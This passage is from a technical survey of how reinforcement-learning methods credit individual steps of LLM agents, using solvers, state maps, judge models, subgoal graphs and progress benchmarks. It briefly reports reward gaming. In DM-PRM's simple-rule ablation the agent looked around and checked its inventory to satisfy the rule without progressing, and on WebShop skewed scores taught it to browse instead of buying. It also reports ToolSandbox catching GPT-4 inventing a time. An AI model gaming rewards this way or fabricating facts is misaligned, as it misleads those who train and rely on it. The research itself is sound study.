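For some tasks, a program can work out the best next move. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three such programs to score steps. An action earns +1 if the program identifies it as best or tied for best, 0 if it is any other legal move, and −1 if it is illegal or unreadable.

- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions. It prefers every move that begins one.
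- In Sudoku, it prefers correct entries in cells that allow only one digit, or otherwise in the cells with the fewest options. A correct entry elsewhere earns 0 and a wrong digit earns −1.
- In Minesweeper, it considers every arrangement of mines that fits the visible clues. It prefers moves that are certainly safe and flags on certain mines. If there are none, it prefers the least risky guess.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each game. The table gives the percentage of games solved:

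| Game | Untrained | GRPO, final result only | Solver scores | Solver playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

The comparison with GRPO is uneven because the methods differed in more than their scores. With solver scores, the model proposed four actions at every state, and training compared each one with the average of the four. The program then played one of the best, so the solver also steered the model toward good positions during training. GRPO had no such help. Both methods generated 256 responses for the first move of each update, but the researchers did not match total computation, and the solver method used twice as many puzzles per update. In Sokoban, a simpler version without the four-way comparison or the steering still reached 22.6%, so most of the gain in that game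 seems to come from the scores themselves. The study evaluated each trained model five times but does not show how much results would vary between training runs.

Reliable scores matter too. When the researchers swapped the +1 and 0 labels on a random 20% of legal moves, Sokoban success fell to 14.6%. With 40% swapped, success was 16.8%, no lower than with 20%, so the experiment doesn't establish how much error is tolerable.

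Most agent tasks have no solver, which limits this approach. For simulated customer-service tasks, Yuan and colleagues instead had a stronger language model suggest three actions at each state and gave the agent +1 for matching any of them. The agent's success rate was 46.4% on held-out airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for GRPO, and 55.3% on retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. But the stronger model had seen the evaluation criteria and a reference solution for each task, so someone had already specified what the task required. The agent also earned nothing for a good action that the stronger model didn't suggest.

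If a solver can supply the best move, why shouldn't the agent simply learn to copy it? Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with imitation.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, uses only the attempts that GRPO already makes. It finds states that occur more than once and compares the actions that the agent took there. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, give the rule as

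$$A^S(s_t, a_t) = \frac{R^S(s_t, a_t) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}, \qquad R^S(s_t, a_t) = \lambda^{T-t} R(\tau)$$

$R(\tau)$ is the final reward of the attempt, and $T$ is the attempt's last step. The discount $\lambda$, normally a little below 1, gives more credit to actions that led to success sooner. The mean and standard deviation are computed over all the steps taken from the same state.

Suppose three attempts at the lotion task reach the same page of search results. One opens the lotion and later buys it correctly. Another opens the same lotion but chooses the wrong scent, and the third opens a body wash. The successful attempt's click gets +1.41 and the other two clicks get −0.71 each. Opening the lotion has the higher average score, but the same click gets opposite scores in two attempts because each score still depends on how its attempt ended.

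The rule gives no score when a state occurs only once, and no useful score when every attempt fails. It also depends on what counts as the same state, since two agents may see the same countertop while only one is holding a hot potato. GiGPO adds its step score to the advantage of the whole attempt, and that sum can also include graph rewards.

### Maps of visited states

Cheng and colleagues' own method, GraphGPO, joins all the attempts at a task into one map. It merges identical states into a single node and draws an arrow for each step between them. It then finds the shortest route from every state to success, even if the route combines parts of different attempts. If each step costs 1, the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

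$$R^G = r_{\text{succ}} \cdot \omega^{\,d(s') + 1}$$

where $d(s')$ is the number of steps from the new state to success, $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success, and $\omega$ is a discount between 0 and 1. A state with no known route gets the largest distance on the map plus one. As in GiGPO, the program then compares steps that start from the same state.

In the lotion example, the lotion's page is three steps from success: select the size, select the scent and buy. With $\omega = 0.5$ and $r_{\text{succ}} = 1$, opening it earns 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 in both attempts, including the one that failed because of a later mistake. The body wash page has no known route to success, so it counts as six steps away, one more than the starting page, which is the furthest point with a known route. Opening the body wash page therefore earns 0.5⁷ = 0.0078.

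According to Cheng and colleagues, early in ALFWorld training about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. GraphGPO raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to 92.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO and 77.9% for GRPO. On WebShop, the model reached 78.7% with GraphGPO, 73.8% with GiGPO and 71.4% with GRPO. Building the map and computing the scores took about 0.04% of the training time.

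The map covers only the current group of attempts, so later updates can't use a route the agent found in an earlier one. *TIGPO* (2026) instead carries the map from one update to the next. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces distance with an estimate of each state's value, pooled over the group's attempts, and scores a step by how much the value rises.

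Distance also leaves many actions tied. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of actions taken from the same state early in training and found that distance gave equal credit to 54.4% of the pairs in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop. They also point out that a short route to success shows that the agent can succeed from a state, not that it usually does.

MileGPO tries to break these ties by finding milestones in the attempts. A candidate milestone is a non-final state that at least one successful attempt visited. Its score rises if attempts that pass through it succeed more often than the group as a whole. For example, if three of eight attempts visit a page, and two of those three succeed while the other five attempts fail, the success rate is 67% for attempts that visited the page and 25% overall. The score also depends on how many of the successful attempts visited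 the state and how well connected it is. The method rewards steps toward milestones and penalizes steps toward "traps," which are states that recur only in failed attempts. If every attempt fails, there are no milestones, but the method can still penalize steps toward a state that the agent kept returning to.

With milestones alone, and no reliability weights or further checks on local progress, the agent solved 73.8% of WebShop tasks, slightly less than the 74.8% that Qian and colleagues got from GraphGPO. The full method reached 78.6%. In the same runs, GiGPO scored 76.2%, ahead of GraphGPO, but Cheng and colleagues reported the opposite order. Gaps of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

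### Asking a model about each step

A general model can judge a step even if no attempt has succeeded. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Their method, DM-PRM, gives it the task and a log of the attempt and asks of every step whether it made progress toward completing the task. The program then converts the probability $p$ into a credit:

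$$c = \frac{p - \text{mean}(p)}{\max(\text{std}(p),\ 0.1)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all steps in all attempts at that task, and the floor of 0.1 prevents small differences from producing large credits. If the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a step with a probability of 0.9 gets a credit of +2. The weighted credit is added to whatever advantage the training method has already computed.

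This is most useful at the start of training. In the first round, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups. Adding the credit to three existing methods gave these success rates, in percent:

| Training method | ALFWorld alone | With DM-PRM | WebShop alone | With DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 90.0 | 59.1 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 91.3 | 66.1 | 69.6 |
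| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 94.0 | 73.8 | 75.9 |

The questions cost less than $20 per ALFWorld training run and took under 2% of the training time. The log also includes the result of the attempt, so the scores are not independent of the outcome. Fan and colleagues found that the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in ALFWorld scores than the outcome did. The model is closed, so they could not check whether it had been trained on similar tasks.

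DM-PRM did less well on ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, where adding it to GiGPO reduced success from 81.1% to 67.8%. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that the question includes an instruction not to count a return to a searched place without a reason, while an agent looking for a second object often has to go back.

The scores also caused a problem on WebShop at first. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases got low scores and its searches got high ones. Because the formula compared all steps together, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. They could see the problem before training by checking the average score for each kind of step.

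Scoring steps with a simple rule worked less well than scoring them with the model. The rule gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and 0 to any other action. The agent responded by looking around and checking its inventory more often, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 updates, it solved 11.7% of validation tasks, compared with 32.0% under plain GRPO and 71.1% with the model's scores. Each result comes from a single training run.

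### Testing a judge's suggestion

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a judge to decide where to look, and then measure the credit by experiment. Their method, ProVer, has three stages:

1. A language model compares a successful attempt with failed attempts from the same group. It picks up to four consecutive steps that may explain the difference.
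2. The program restores the environment to the moment before those steps and the moment after them. The current agent continues eight times from each point.
3. The difference between the two success rates is the score for the segment. The program adds it to the advantage of those steps if it is positive and ignores it otherwise.

If the agent succeeds in two of eight runs started before the segment and five of eight started after it, the segment's score is 5/8 − 2/8 = 0.375. This score approximates the progress in AgentPRM, but it is calculated from new runs by the current agent instead of predicted by a trained model.

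Eight runs give only a rough estimate. If a segment makes no difference and the agent has a 50% chance of success both before and after it, the runs from after the segment will still produce more successes about 40% of the time. Since the method discards negative estimates, this noise can add credit but never remove it. A judge that picks sensible segments limits this error. On question answering, 62.5% of the main judge's segments got a positive score, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen ones.

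Jung and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering. ProVer averaged 64.4%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 59.7% for the version with random segments. CriticSearch, an existing method that used the same language model's verdicts directly as scores, reached 62.3%. GRPO with a matching number of extra attempts reached 59.8%. But ProVer generated only 2–17% more text than ordinary GRPO, so this control provides little evidence about the effect of much larger groups.

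ProVer requires at least one success in a group of attempts, and the researchers applied it only where fewer than half the attempts succeeded. It also needs an environment that a program can rewind. Rewinding is easy in a mock shop but often impossible once an agent has sent a real email or placed a real order.

### State maps and subgoal graphs

Researchers use "graph" for both GraphGPO's map of visited states and a graph of subgoals, but the map records where attempts went, while a subgoal graph records what the task requires. On the map, a node is a situation, such as a particular product page, and an arrow means that some attempt moved from one situation to another. In a subgoal graph, a node is a condition, such as having the right size selected, and an arrow means that one condition presupposes another. An agent that clicks back and forth between two pages creates a loop on the map,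 whereas a subgoal graph has no loops.

The difference matters most when every attempt fails. If all eight attempts buy a cheap body wash, the map has no route to success, so there are no distances to compare. The subgoal graph still marks the price as right and the product type as wrong. All eight attempts would get the same score here, but if one had opened the right lotion, it would get credit for that step.

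A map can also give credit for unnecessary steps when the agent succeeds. If the agent keeps finding a discount code in the user's inbox, the inbox lies on a route to success and may even become a milestone. A subgoal graph gives no credit for checking the inbox because the purchase doesn't require it, although the final reward may still reinforce the visit.

An example from Qian and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer requirements from attempts. The task was to buy a kelly green shirt in a youth fit and size x-small for less than $40. The successful attempt included the correct price limit in its search, while the failed one searched for shirts between $40 and $50. Both searches listed the same $16.99 shirt, and both attempts opened it and selected the color and size. The successful attempt also selected the youth fit, but the failed one bought the shirt without it. MileGPO's reliability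 weights gave more credit to the successful attempt's search, which Qian and colleagues present as a correction for the price limit. However, the failure seems to have come from the missing fit. A subgoal for the fit would have placed the difference in credit at the step that selected it.

Somebody has to supply the graph's requirements and arrows, by hand or from an existing task description, as the next section explains. If a requirement is missing, the agent gets no credit for meeting it, and a wrong arrow can cause the agent to miss credit it has earned. Scoring with the graph also requires a reliable way to tell which conditions hold after each step.

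Even a correct graph leaves some useful steps unscored. An agent looking for a potato may open five empty cupboards before finding it, and none of those steps meets a subgoal. DM-PRM can give credit for searching somewhere new. AgentPRM and ProVer can also measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Whether a step meets a subgoal doesn't show this, because meeting one may change the chance a lot or hardly at all.

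The table compares what each source needs beyond the ordinary attempts and a check of the final result.

| Source of scores | Step labels | Extra attempts | Solver | Judge | Task specification | Can give a signal if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM | Estimated from final results | 16 per task to train the scoring model | No | No | No | Yes, once trained |
| Verifiable Process Rewards | No | Four candidate actions per state | Yes | No | Built into the solver | Yes |
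| GiGPO, GraphGPO | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| MileGPO | No | No | No | No | No | Only penalties for steps toward traps |
| DM-PRM | No | No | No | One question per step | One question text per environment | Yes |
| ProVer | No | 16 continuations per tested segment | No | Chooses the segment | No | No |
| Subgoal graph | No | No | No | Only where a program can't check the subgoals | Subgoals and prerequisites for each task | Yes, if attempts meet different subgoals |

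## Building the subgoal graph

A person can write the subgoals and arrows for the lotion purchase in a few minutes. Training may need graphs for thousands of tasks, so researchers use general rules, existing programs or language models to produce them. Each approach still requires some judgment from the designer.

### Writing the conditions

A usable subgoal states a condition and names the evidence that would establish it. "Find a good lotion" is a poor subgoal because nobody could say exactly when the agent has done it. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes subgoals from the program that judges the final result, and its record format works well as a template. Each record contains a function that checks the condition, the data the function reads, the earliest point at which the check makes sense, and any other conditions that this condition depends on. The function can return satisfied,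 unsatisfied, violated or unknown. "Unknown" is useful because there may be no evidence about a product's price until the agent opens the product page, and recording a failure before then would be wrong.

A subgoal must also be worded so that it stays true as the agent moves on to later steps. In the hot potato task, "the agent is holding the potato" becomes true when the agent picks up the potato and false when the agent puts it on the countertop. If placing the potato requires that condition to stay true, the agent violates the requirement by finishing the task. "The agent has picked up the potato" avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that definitions must distinguish moving on from undoing earlier progress.

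The instructions for DARS show how easily a cycle can slip into the graph. DARS relies on an annotator, a language model that reads each finished attempt and marks its subgoals. Its instructions for household tasks were to mark an error if the agent picked up an unheated object when the task called for a hot one. Read literally, this makes heating a prerequisite of the pickup, but the agent has to pick up the object before heating it, so it could never start. The annotator evidently didn't take the rule literally. In a sample of household attempts, it marked the heating, cooling or cleaning as done in 117, and in all of them it had marked the pickup as done by that point. A program that followed the rule exactly would have withheld credit for the pickup.

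### Drawing the arrows

One way to test a proposed arrow from A to B is to imagine that B holds and A does not. If B still counts toward the task, the arrow does not belong in the graph. The usual order of events is not enough to justify an arrow. Even if the agent nearly always chooses the size first, an arrow from size to scent would make a wrong size count against a correct scent. When Chen and colleagues arranged the shopping requirements in a chain like this, the trained agent did much worse.

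*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, drawing an arrow from subgoal A to subgoal B exactly when the evidence for B must cite an event that A produced. It trains agents to work through a series of images, seeing only one at a time, so they have to save whatever they will need later. In one task, the agent reads the text in successive images and later has to say which image contained a given word. A saved note counts only if it cites the successful text-reading call that produced it, so the graph has an arrow from reading the text to saving the note.

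### The lotion graph

For the lotion purchase, the four subgoals could look like this:

| Subgoal | Condition | Evidence | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The product is a body lotion | Title and description on the product page | None |
| Size | The requested size is selected for this product | Selected option after the click | Type |
| Scent | The requested scent is selected for this product | Selected option after the click | Type |
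| Price | The product costs no more than the limit | Price on the product page | None |

The prerequisites follow the general DARS rule for WebShop, which gives each request one subgoal for the product type, one for each requested attribute or option, and one for the price if the user set a limit. The product type is a prerequisite for the attributes and options.

The words "for this product" matter because the agent can select a size and then open a different lotion. The product type is then still correct, but the size is no longer selected. Chen and colleagues tell the annotator to cancel selections when the agent leaves a product without buying it.

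### Should price depend on product type?

Price may not belong on its own in the graph. Li and colleagues describe a WebShop attempt in which the user wanted a men's tuxedo shirt in a given color and size for less than $40. The agent opened a T-shirt priced between $1.99 and $8.99, selected the right color and size, and bought it. Under the DARS rules, the price keeps its full value even though the product type is wrong, but buying a cheap T-shirt brings the user no closer to getting the tuxedo shirt. WebShop's own score ties credit for price to the product type. The evidence rule in ViStep-RL gives no obvious reason to separate price from size either, because the agent reads the price and selects the size on the same product page.

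The argument for treating the budget as an independent subgoal is that an agent can succeed or fail at it separately. An agent that includes the price limit in its search has done something useful, whichever result it opens next. If it then opens the wrong type of product, lowering its credit for the price would make it harder for the agent to learn which choice was wrong.

If the price subgoal describes the search, it should stand alone. In the table above it describes the product, so there is a good case for adding an arrow from type to price, although DARS doesn't have one. Chen and colleagues report no run that varies only this arrow, so its effect on training is an open question.

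Even the arrow from type to size is disputable. In the T-shirt example, VICT gives positive credit to the clicks on color and size and assigns the blame to the purchase, whereas DARS would discount those clicks.

### Rules for each kind of task

Chen and colleagues wrote one set of rules for each kind of task in DARS:

- For a household task, each object gets a chain like the one for the hot potato, with cooling, cleaning or nothing in place of heating as the task requires.
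- For a shopping task, the rule is the one behind the lotion graph.
- For a search question, each fact that the agent must find is a subgoal. The facts form a chain that ends in the answer.
- For a mathematics problem, the chain consists of the necessary intermediate results and the answer.

The annotator lists the task's subgoals, and a program adds the arrows between them. The annotator makes a separate list for each attempt, so two attempts at the same search question could have different numbers of facts. This is less likely with a shopping request, because the requirements are stated in the request.

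In an early version, the annotator produced a single chain for a task such as putting two pillows on a sofa, so an agent could complete the chain with one pillow. Chen and colleagues replayed 123 recorded household attempts, 48 of them at tasks with several objects. With the early instructions, none of the 48 got a separate chain for each object, and 12% of all failed attempts ended with a complete or nearly complete graph. After the researchers added rules for counting and identifying objects, all 48 did, and that share fell to 2%. The average completeness of successful attempts hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.89.

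### Graphs compiled from task programs

ViStep-RL doesn't need a language model to write its graphs, because it generates its own tasks from existing labeled image collections, using 34 types of task program. Fixed rules turn the labels into subgoals, arrows, expected evidence and a correct answer. A language model only helps word the instructions, and the agent is never given the graph.

The program adds the answer last and draws an arrow to it from every subgoal that leads nowhere else. The answer is therefore the only end node, and every other subgoal is one of its ancestors. Applied to the lotion task, this rule would add a purchase node with arrows from size, scent and price. The node would close a gap in the four-part graph, in which an agent can satisfy every condition and never click "buy." (DARS covers this case in its instructions to the annotator, which treat selections on a product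 that the agent never buys as lost.)

This method gives exact graphs, but it works only for someone who controls how the tasks are made. It doesn't help with free-form customer requests.

### Conditions extracted from the final check

Many tasks come with a program that checks particular facts about the result before returning a score. VICT turns those facts into separate conditions. Some come from comparing the final state with the required one, for example by checking whether a database field has the right value. Others come from the branches and assertions in the program's code. Where neither is enough, the researchers write a small adapter, for example to read product details from a page.

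To find out whether the extracted conditions are complete, they test whether the conditions can reproduce the original score:

$$\epsilon_x = \max_{\tau \in S_x} \left| F_x(z(\tau)) - V_x(\tau) \right|$$

Here $V_x(\tau)$ is the original program's score for trajectory $\tau$ on task $x$. The list $z(\tau)$ holds the final status of each extracted condition, and $F_x$ combines those statuses into a score. $S_x$ is a set of recorded attempts and deliberately altered copies of them. VICT accepts the conditions only if the largest difference, $\epsilon_x$, is within a tolerance. The tolerance is zero for exact verifiers, and for graded scores the researchers fix it before training.

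Suppose the lotion task has a pass-or-fail check and the extraction misses product type. $F_x$ then returns 1 whenever size, scent and price are right. If all the recorded failures involve a wrong scent, $F_x$ agrees with the original program on every attempt and the omission goes unnoticed. But if the lotion in a successful attempt is replaced with a body wash that meets the other conditions, the original program returns 0 while $F_x$ still returns 1, so $\epsilon_x = 1$ and the conditions fail the test.

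Li and colleagues ran the test on ALFWorld, WebShop, and retail and airline customer-service tasks. The conditions reproduced the score of 99.7–100% of the recorded attempts and 98.6–99.6% of the altered ones. VICT stops using a group of conditions if only that group fails, and gives no step credit for a task if the combined score is wrong. Tasks averaged 5.8 to 11.2 conditions, and each kind of task took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work and 118 to 238 lines of code.

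The formula does not include the arrows that show dependencies between subgoals. The lotion conditions would pass with or without an arrow from type to price, because the final score is the same either way. Someone still has to supply the dependencies, such as a rule that the customer must confirm before the agent changes a record. The extracted conditions also inherit any gap in the original check. If the check ignores what the agent tells the customer, the conditions can ignore it too and still pass.

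### Milestones written by a language model

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write subgoals for web tasks with no such program to take apart. The tasks came from WebArena-Lite, a benchmark set on simulated websites, where agents most often failed by getting stuck partway, typically repeating the same few actions. One task, finding where the series *The Chair* was filmed in Pennsylvania, has two natural milestones: identifying the college from Wikipedia, then finding it on a map. An agent opened the page for a 2007 film of the same name and never recovered.

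In the training method MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of milestones from the task and the current state of the website. The prompt includes two examples for each category of website, in random order so that the model doesn't copy a fixed pattern. Wang and colleagues, who developed MiRA, revised the prompt until the milestones agreed well with the results of recorded attempts.

Completing every milestone was a useful but far from perfect sign of success. Attempts that did so succeeded 79% of the time, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed every milestone, so the agent often found a valid route that skipped at least one. The share of milestones completed was a better guide than whether all of them were. When we compared a random successful attempt with a random failed one, the successful attempt had the larger share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

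MiRA therefore uses milestones to measure progress and does not require all of them. It takes successful attempts and gives each step a progress label between 0 and 1. If the agent completes milestone $j$ of $K$ at step $t_j$ and the next one at step $t_{j+1}$, the label for a step $t$ between them is

$$p_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\frac{j}{K} + \alpha_t\frac{j+1}{K}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}$$

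With three milestones, the label is 1/3 when the agent completes one and 2/3 when it completes two. The label reaches 1 only when the attempt ends, so closing steps such as a final check also count as progress. If the agent completes its second milestone at step 4 and the attempt ends at step 9, step 7 is 60% of the way from step 4 to step 9 and gets a label of 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1 ≈ 0.87. The formula spreads progress evenly between milestones, so a detour gets the same credit as a useful step.

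A second model learns to predict these labels from the task and the current state. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward when predicted progress rises and another for finishing the task. A separate model estimates the chance of final success.

Training with MiRA raised Gemma3-12B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 6.4% to 43.0%. WebRL, the previous best method for open models, had reached 38.4%, while GPT-4-Turbo solved 17.6% of tasks and GPT-4o 13.9%. The 36.6-point gain comes from the whole training procedure, so it overstates what the milestones contributed. Wang and colleagues also tried milestones without training. They had Gemini review the list as it worked and plan its next actions around the milestones it had not yet reached, which raised its success rate by about 10 points.

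Here is how the four methods obtain their graphs or lists:

| Method | Source of the conditions | Source of the arrows | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARS | Annotator, following rules for each kind of task | The same rules | Replaying recorded attempts |
| ViStep-RL | Task program | Evidence that one subgoal must cite from another | Replaying a reference solution |
| VICT | Program that judges the final result | Dependency rules in the adapter | Reproducing the original score |
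| MiRA | Language model | None | Comparing milestones with final success |

### Links of different strengths

An arrow can represent a partial dependency. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops graded links for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a written response. A common approach is to have a judge score each criterion separately, then add up the weighted scores. A response can then earn credit for using evidence even though its facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gives no medical advice. Lv and colleagues call it false credit propagation when a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant is absent.

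The GEAR method builds a graph of the criteria once for each query and uses it for every response to that query. When a parent criterion fails, a weak prerequisite link reduces the dependent criterion's probability to 60% of its value, and a strong one reduces it to 20%. An activation link reduces it to zero, because the dependent criterion applies only when its parent holds. For example, the disclaimer penalty should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

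The judge is often unsure whether a parent holds, so GEAR works with probabilities:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \to i} \bigl[\lambda_{ji} + (1 - \lambda_{ji})\,q_j\bigr]$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $q_i$ is its adjusted probability, and the product runs over the criterion's parents $j$. Each link always keeps the share $\lambda_{ji}$, and how much of the rest it keeps depends on $q_j$, the parent's own adjusted probability. Suppose the judge gives a criterion 0.9 but gives its only parent 0.3:

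| Link | Share kept if the parent fails | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.65 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40 |
| Activation | 0 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |

When a criterion has several prerequisites, their factors multiply, so a criterion with two failed strong prerequisites keeps 4% of its probability. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the total of the positive weights.

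Lv and colleagues trained two models with this reward and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 with GEAR and 66.4 with the plain weighted sum. Hard gating, which removes a criterion completely when its parent fails, gave 64.0. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, with 73.9, 66.6 and 64.1. These results suggest that an uncertain judge can do a lot of damage under hard gating, because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it.

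These experiments scored single responses, so they don't show that the same link strengths suit agents that take many steps. But graded links offer a compromise in the dispute over price credit. With a weak link from type to price, an agent that chose a cheap body wash would keep 60% of its credit for price.

### Checking the graph before training

The easiest check is for cycles. A program repeatedly removes every subgoal that has no remaining prerequisites. If it removes them all, the graph has no cycles. If some remain, each one is in a cycle or depends on one. The DARS rule for hot objects, taken literally, would fail this check.

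The next check is to replay a known correct solution and see whether every subgoal holds by the end, as ViStep-RL does for its task programs. The replay catches conditions that the agent could never satisfy, such as selecting an option that the shop doesn't offer. However, it tests only one route. To find valid routes that the graph excludes, the designer needs to collect varied successful attempts and list the subgoals each one missed. If many successful attempts skip a subgoal, either the task doesn't require it or the checker fails to recognize it, and reading a few of them will usually show which.

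The designer of a subgoal graph may have to decide which routes to an answer count as valid. The larger ViStep-RL agent gave the right answer in 67.5% of 200 test tasks but satisfied every subgoal in only 60.0%. The 7.5% of tasks with a right answer but unmet subgoals may include both lucky guesses and sound methods that the graph doesn't recognize. ViStep-RL treats them all as incomplete because the evidence doesn't support the answer.

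If a failed attempt completes every subgoal in the graph, the graph probably lacks a condition, as with the single chain for two pillows. Recorded failures may not reveal every missing condition, so it also helps to alter successful attempts by changing one requirement at a time, as VICT does.

### How finely to divide the task

A graph with a single subgoal, such as "the hot potato is on the countertop," is only an outcome reward. If every click is a subgoal, the graph describes one solution and gives no credit to an agent that finds another. Chen and colleagues ask the annotator to use the minimum number of steps that a mathematics problem needs. The annotator must derive these from the problem and a reference solution, because a student's solution may include unnecessary steps.

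Dividing a requirement also changes how much it counts. DARS weights all subgoals equally, so each of the four in the lotion graph is worth a quarter of the total. If the designer split size into "open the size menu" and "select the size," size would account for two-fifths of the total. ViStep-RL allows different weights but sets them all to 1 by default.

The pilot runs can help show how detailed the graph should be. If the agent finds a lotion in almost every attempt but almost never buys the right one, the graph needs more detail after the product page, and extra detail before that page would add little.

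### Tasks with several valid routes

A condition that describes a result leaves the method open, but it may also need to allow a fallback. In one VICT retail task, a customer wants a full-size keyboard with clicky keys and a backlight, but will accept one without a backlight if the first choice is out of stock. The first choice is out of stock, so a subgoal that required the backlight would make the task impossible.

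Sometimes the routes differ in their prerequisites. Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with two kinds of arrow in a graph for the game Crafter. AND-arrows show that making a wooden sword requires both collecting wood and placing a table. OR-arrows show that, in their graph, either a wooden or a stone sword is enough for defeating a zombie. A language model extracts the graph from the paper describing the game and from part of the game's code. They warn that without this material, language models often suggest plausible-sounding subgoals that the game doesn't allow.

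ViStep-RL has no OR-arrows, and a subgoal counts only when all its ancestors hold. A designer can often allow for alternatives by merging them into one condition, such as "the agent has a sword." If the alternative routes share few intermediate results, it may be better to keep only the conditions that every route must satisfy.

### When prerequisites are unclear

Open-ended work is harder to represent as a graph. In a market report, for example, a clear recommendation seems to depend on accurate figures, but it could still be useful to a reader if one minor figure is wrong. It is even less clear whether good organization depends on complete research. Chen and colleagues tested DARS only on tasks with identifiable conditions and prerequisites, and leave its use on open-ended tasks an open question. Li and colleagues write that criteria from a prompt alone would not be enough for VICT, because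 each condition must rest on evidence that someone can inspect.

A strict gate can withhold credit for sound work, so if careful people disagree about an arrow, a weak link or no arrow is safer. A graph with no arrows is a checklist like MiRA's. It can still show that one attempt got further than another, but it also credits work that rests on a mistake.

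## Deciding which subgoals have been met

Once a task has a subgoal graph, a program or a model must record which subgoals the agent met in each attempt, and when. Researchers first used these records to evaluate agents, because it is hard to tell from a success rate near zero how far an agent got. They later used them for training. Four benchmarks show the main options, and differ mostly in how they treat order and alternative routes.

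### Benchmarks that measure partial progress

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, divided many of their tasks into a sequence of subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, the agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. A program compares the state after each step with a text pattern for each subgoal and computes a progress rate:

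$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

$K$ is the number of subgoals, and $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if state $s_i$ matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. In one attempt, opening the fridge raised the rate from 0 to 0.25. Because of the maximum, the rate never falls, even if the agent later undoes its work. That is reasonable for measuring how far an agent got, but a training signal built this way would not penalize the step that undid the work.

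Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the original problems so that each task has only one sequence of subgoals, though the agent may still take detours between them. To test the automatic progress rate, four of these researchers rated the progress of 60 attempts at each of eight kinds of task without seeing it. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate for every kind of task. However, the raters came from the team that wrote the subgoals, so other people might judge progress differently.

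*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph instead of a sequence for tasks on a desktop computer and a phone. Each node is a checkpoint with a function that tests the current state. A checkpoint becomes active once all its prerequisites hold, and the program tests the active checkpoints after every action. The agent can therefore reach independent checkpoints in any order. A condition met too early counts only if it still holds when its checkpoint becomes active.

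The checkpoints describe states rather than actions, so an agent gets the same credit whether it edits a file from the command line or in a graphical editor. CRAB reports the share of checkpoints completed as well as the success rate. GPT-4o solved 14.17% of the 120 tasks both alone and as a team with a separate agent for each device, but it completed 38.01% of the checkpoints alone and 33.34% as a team.

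*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an attempt after it ends by finding the best match between its turns and a graph of milestones. One task is to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. The agent must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, before it calls the messaging tool. The message must then appear in the phone's database. A program scores how closely each turn resembles each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then finds the assignment of milestones to turns that has the highest average score and follows the order set by the graph's arrows.

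ToolSandbox also has "minefields," which are events that must not happen. In one task, the agent needed the current time but had no tool to find it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, which matched a minefield and reduced the score for the whole attempt to zero.

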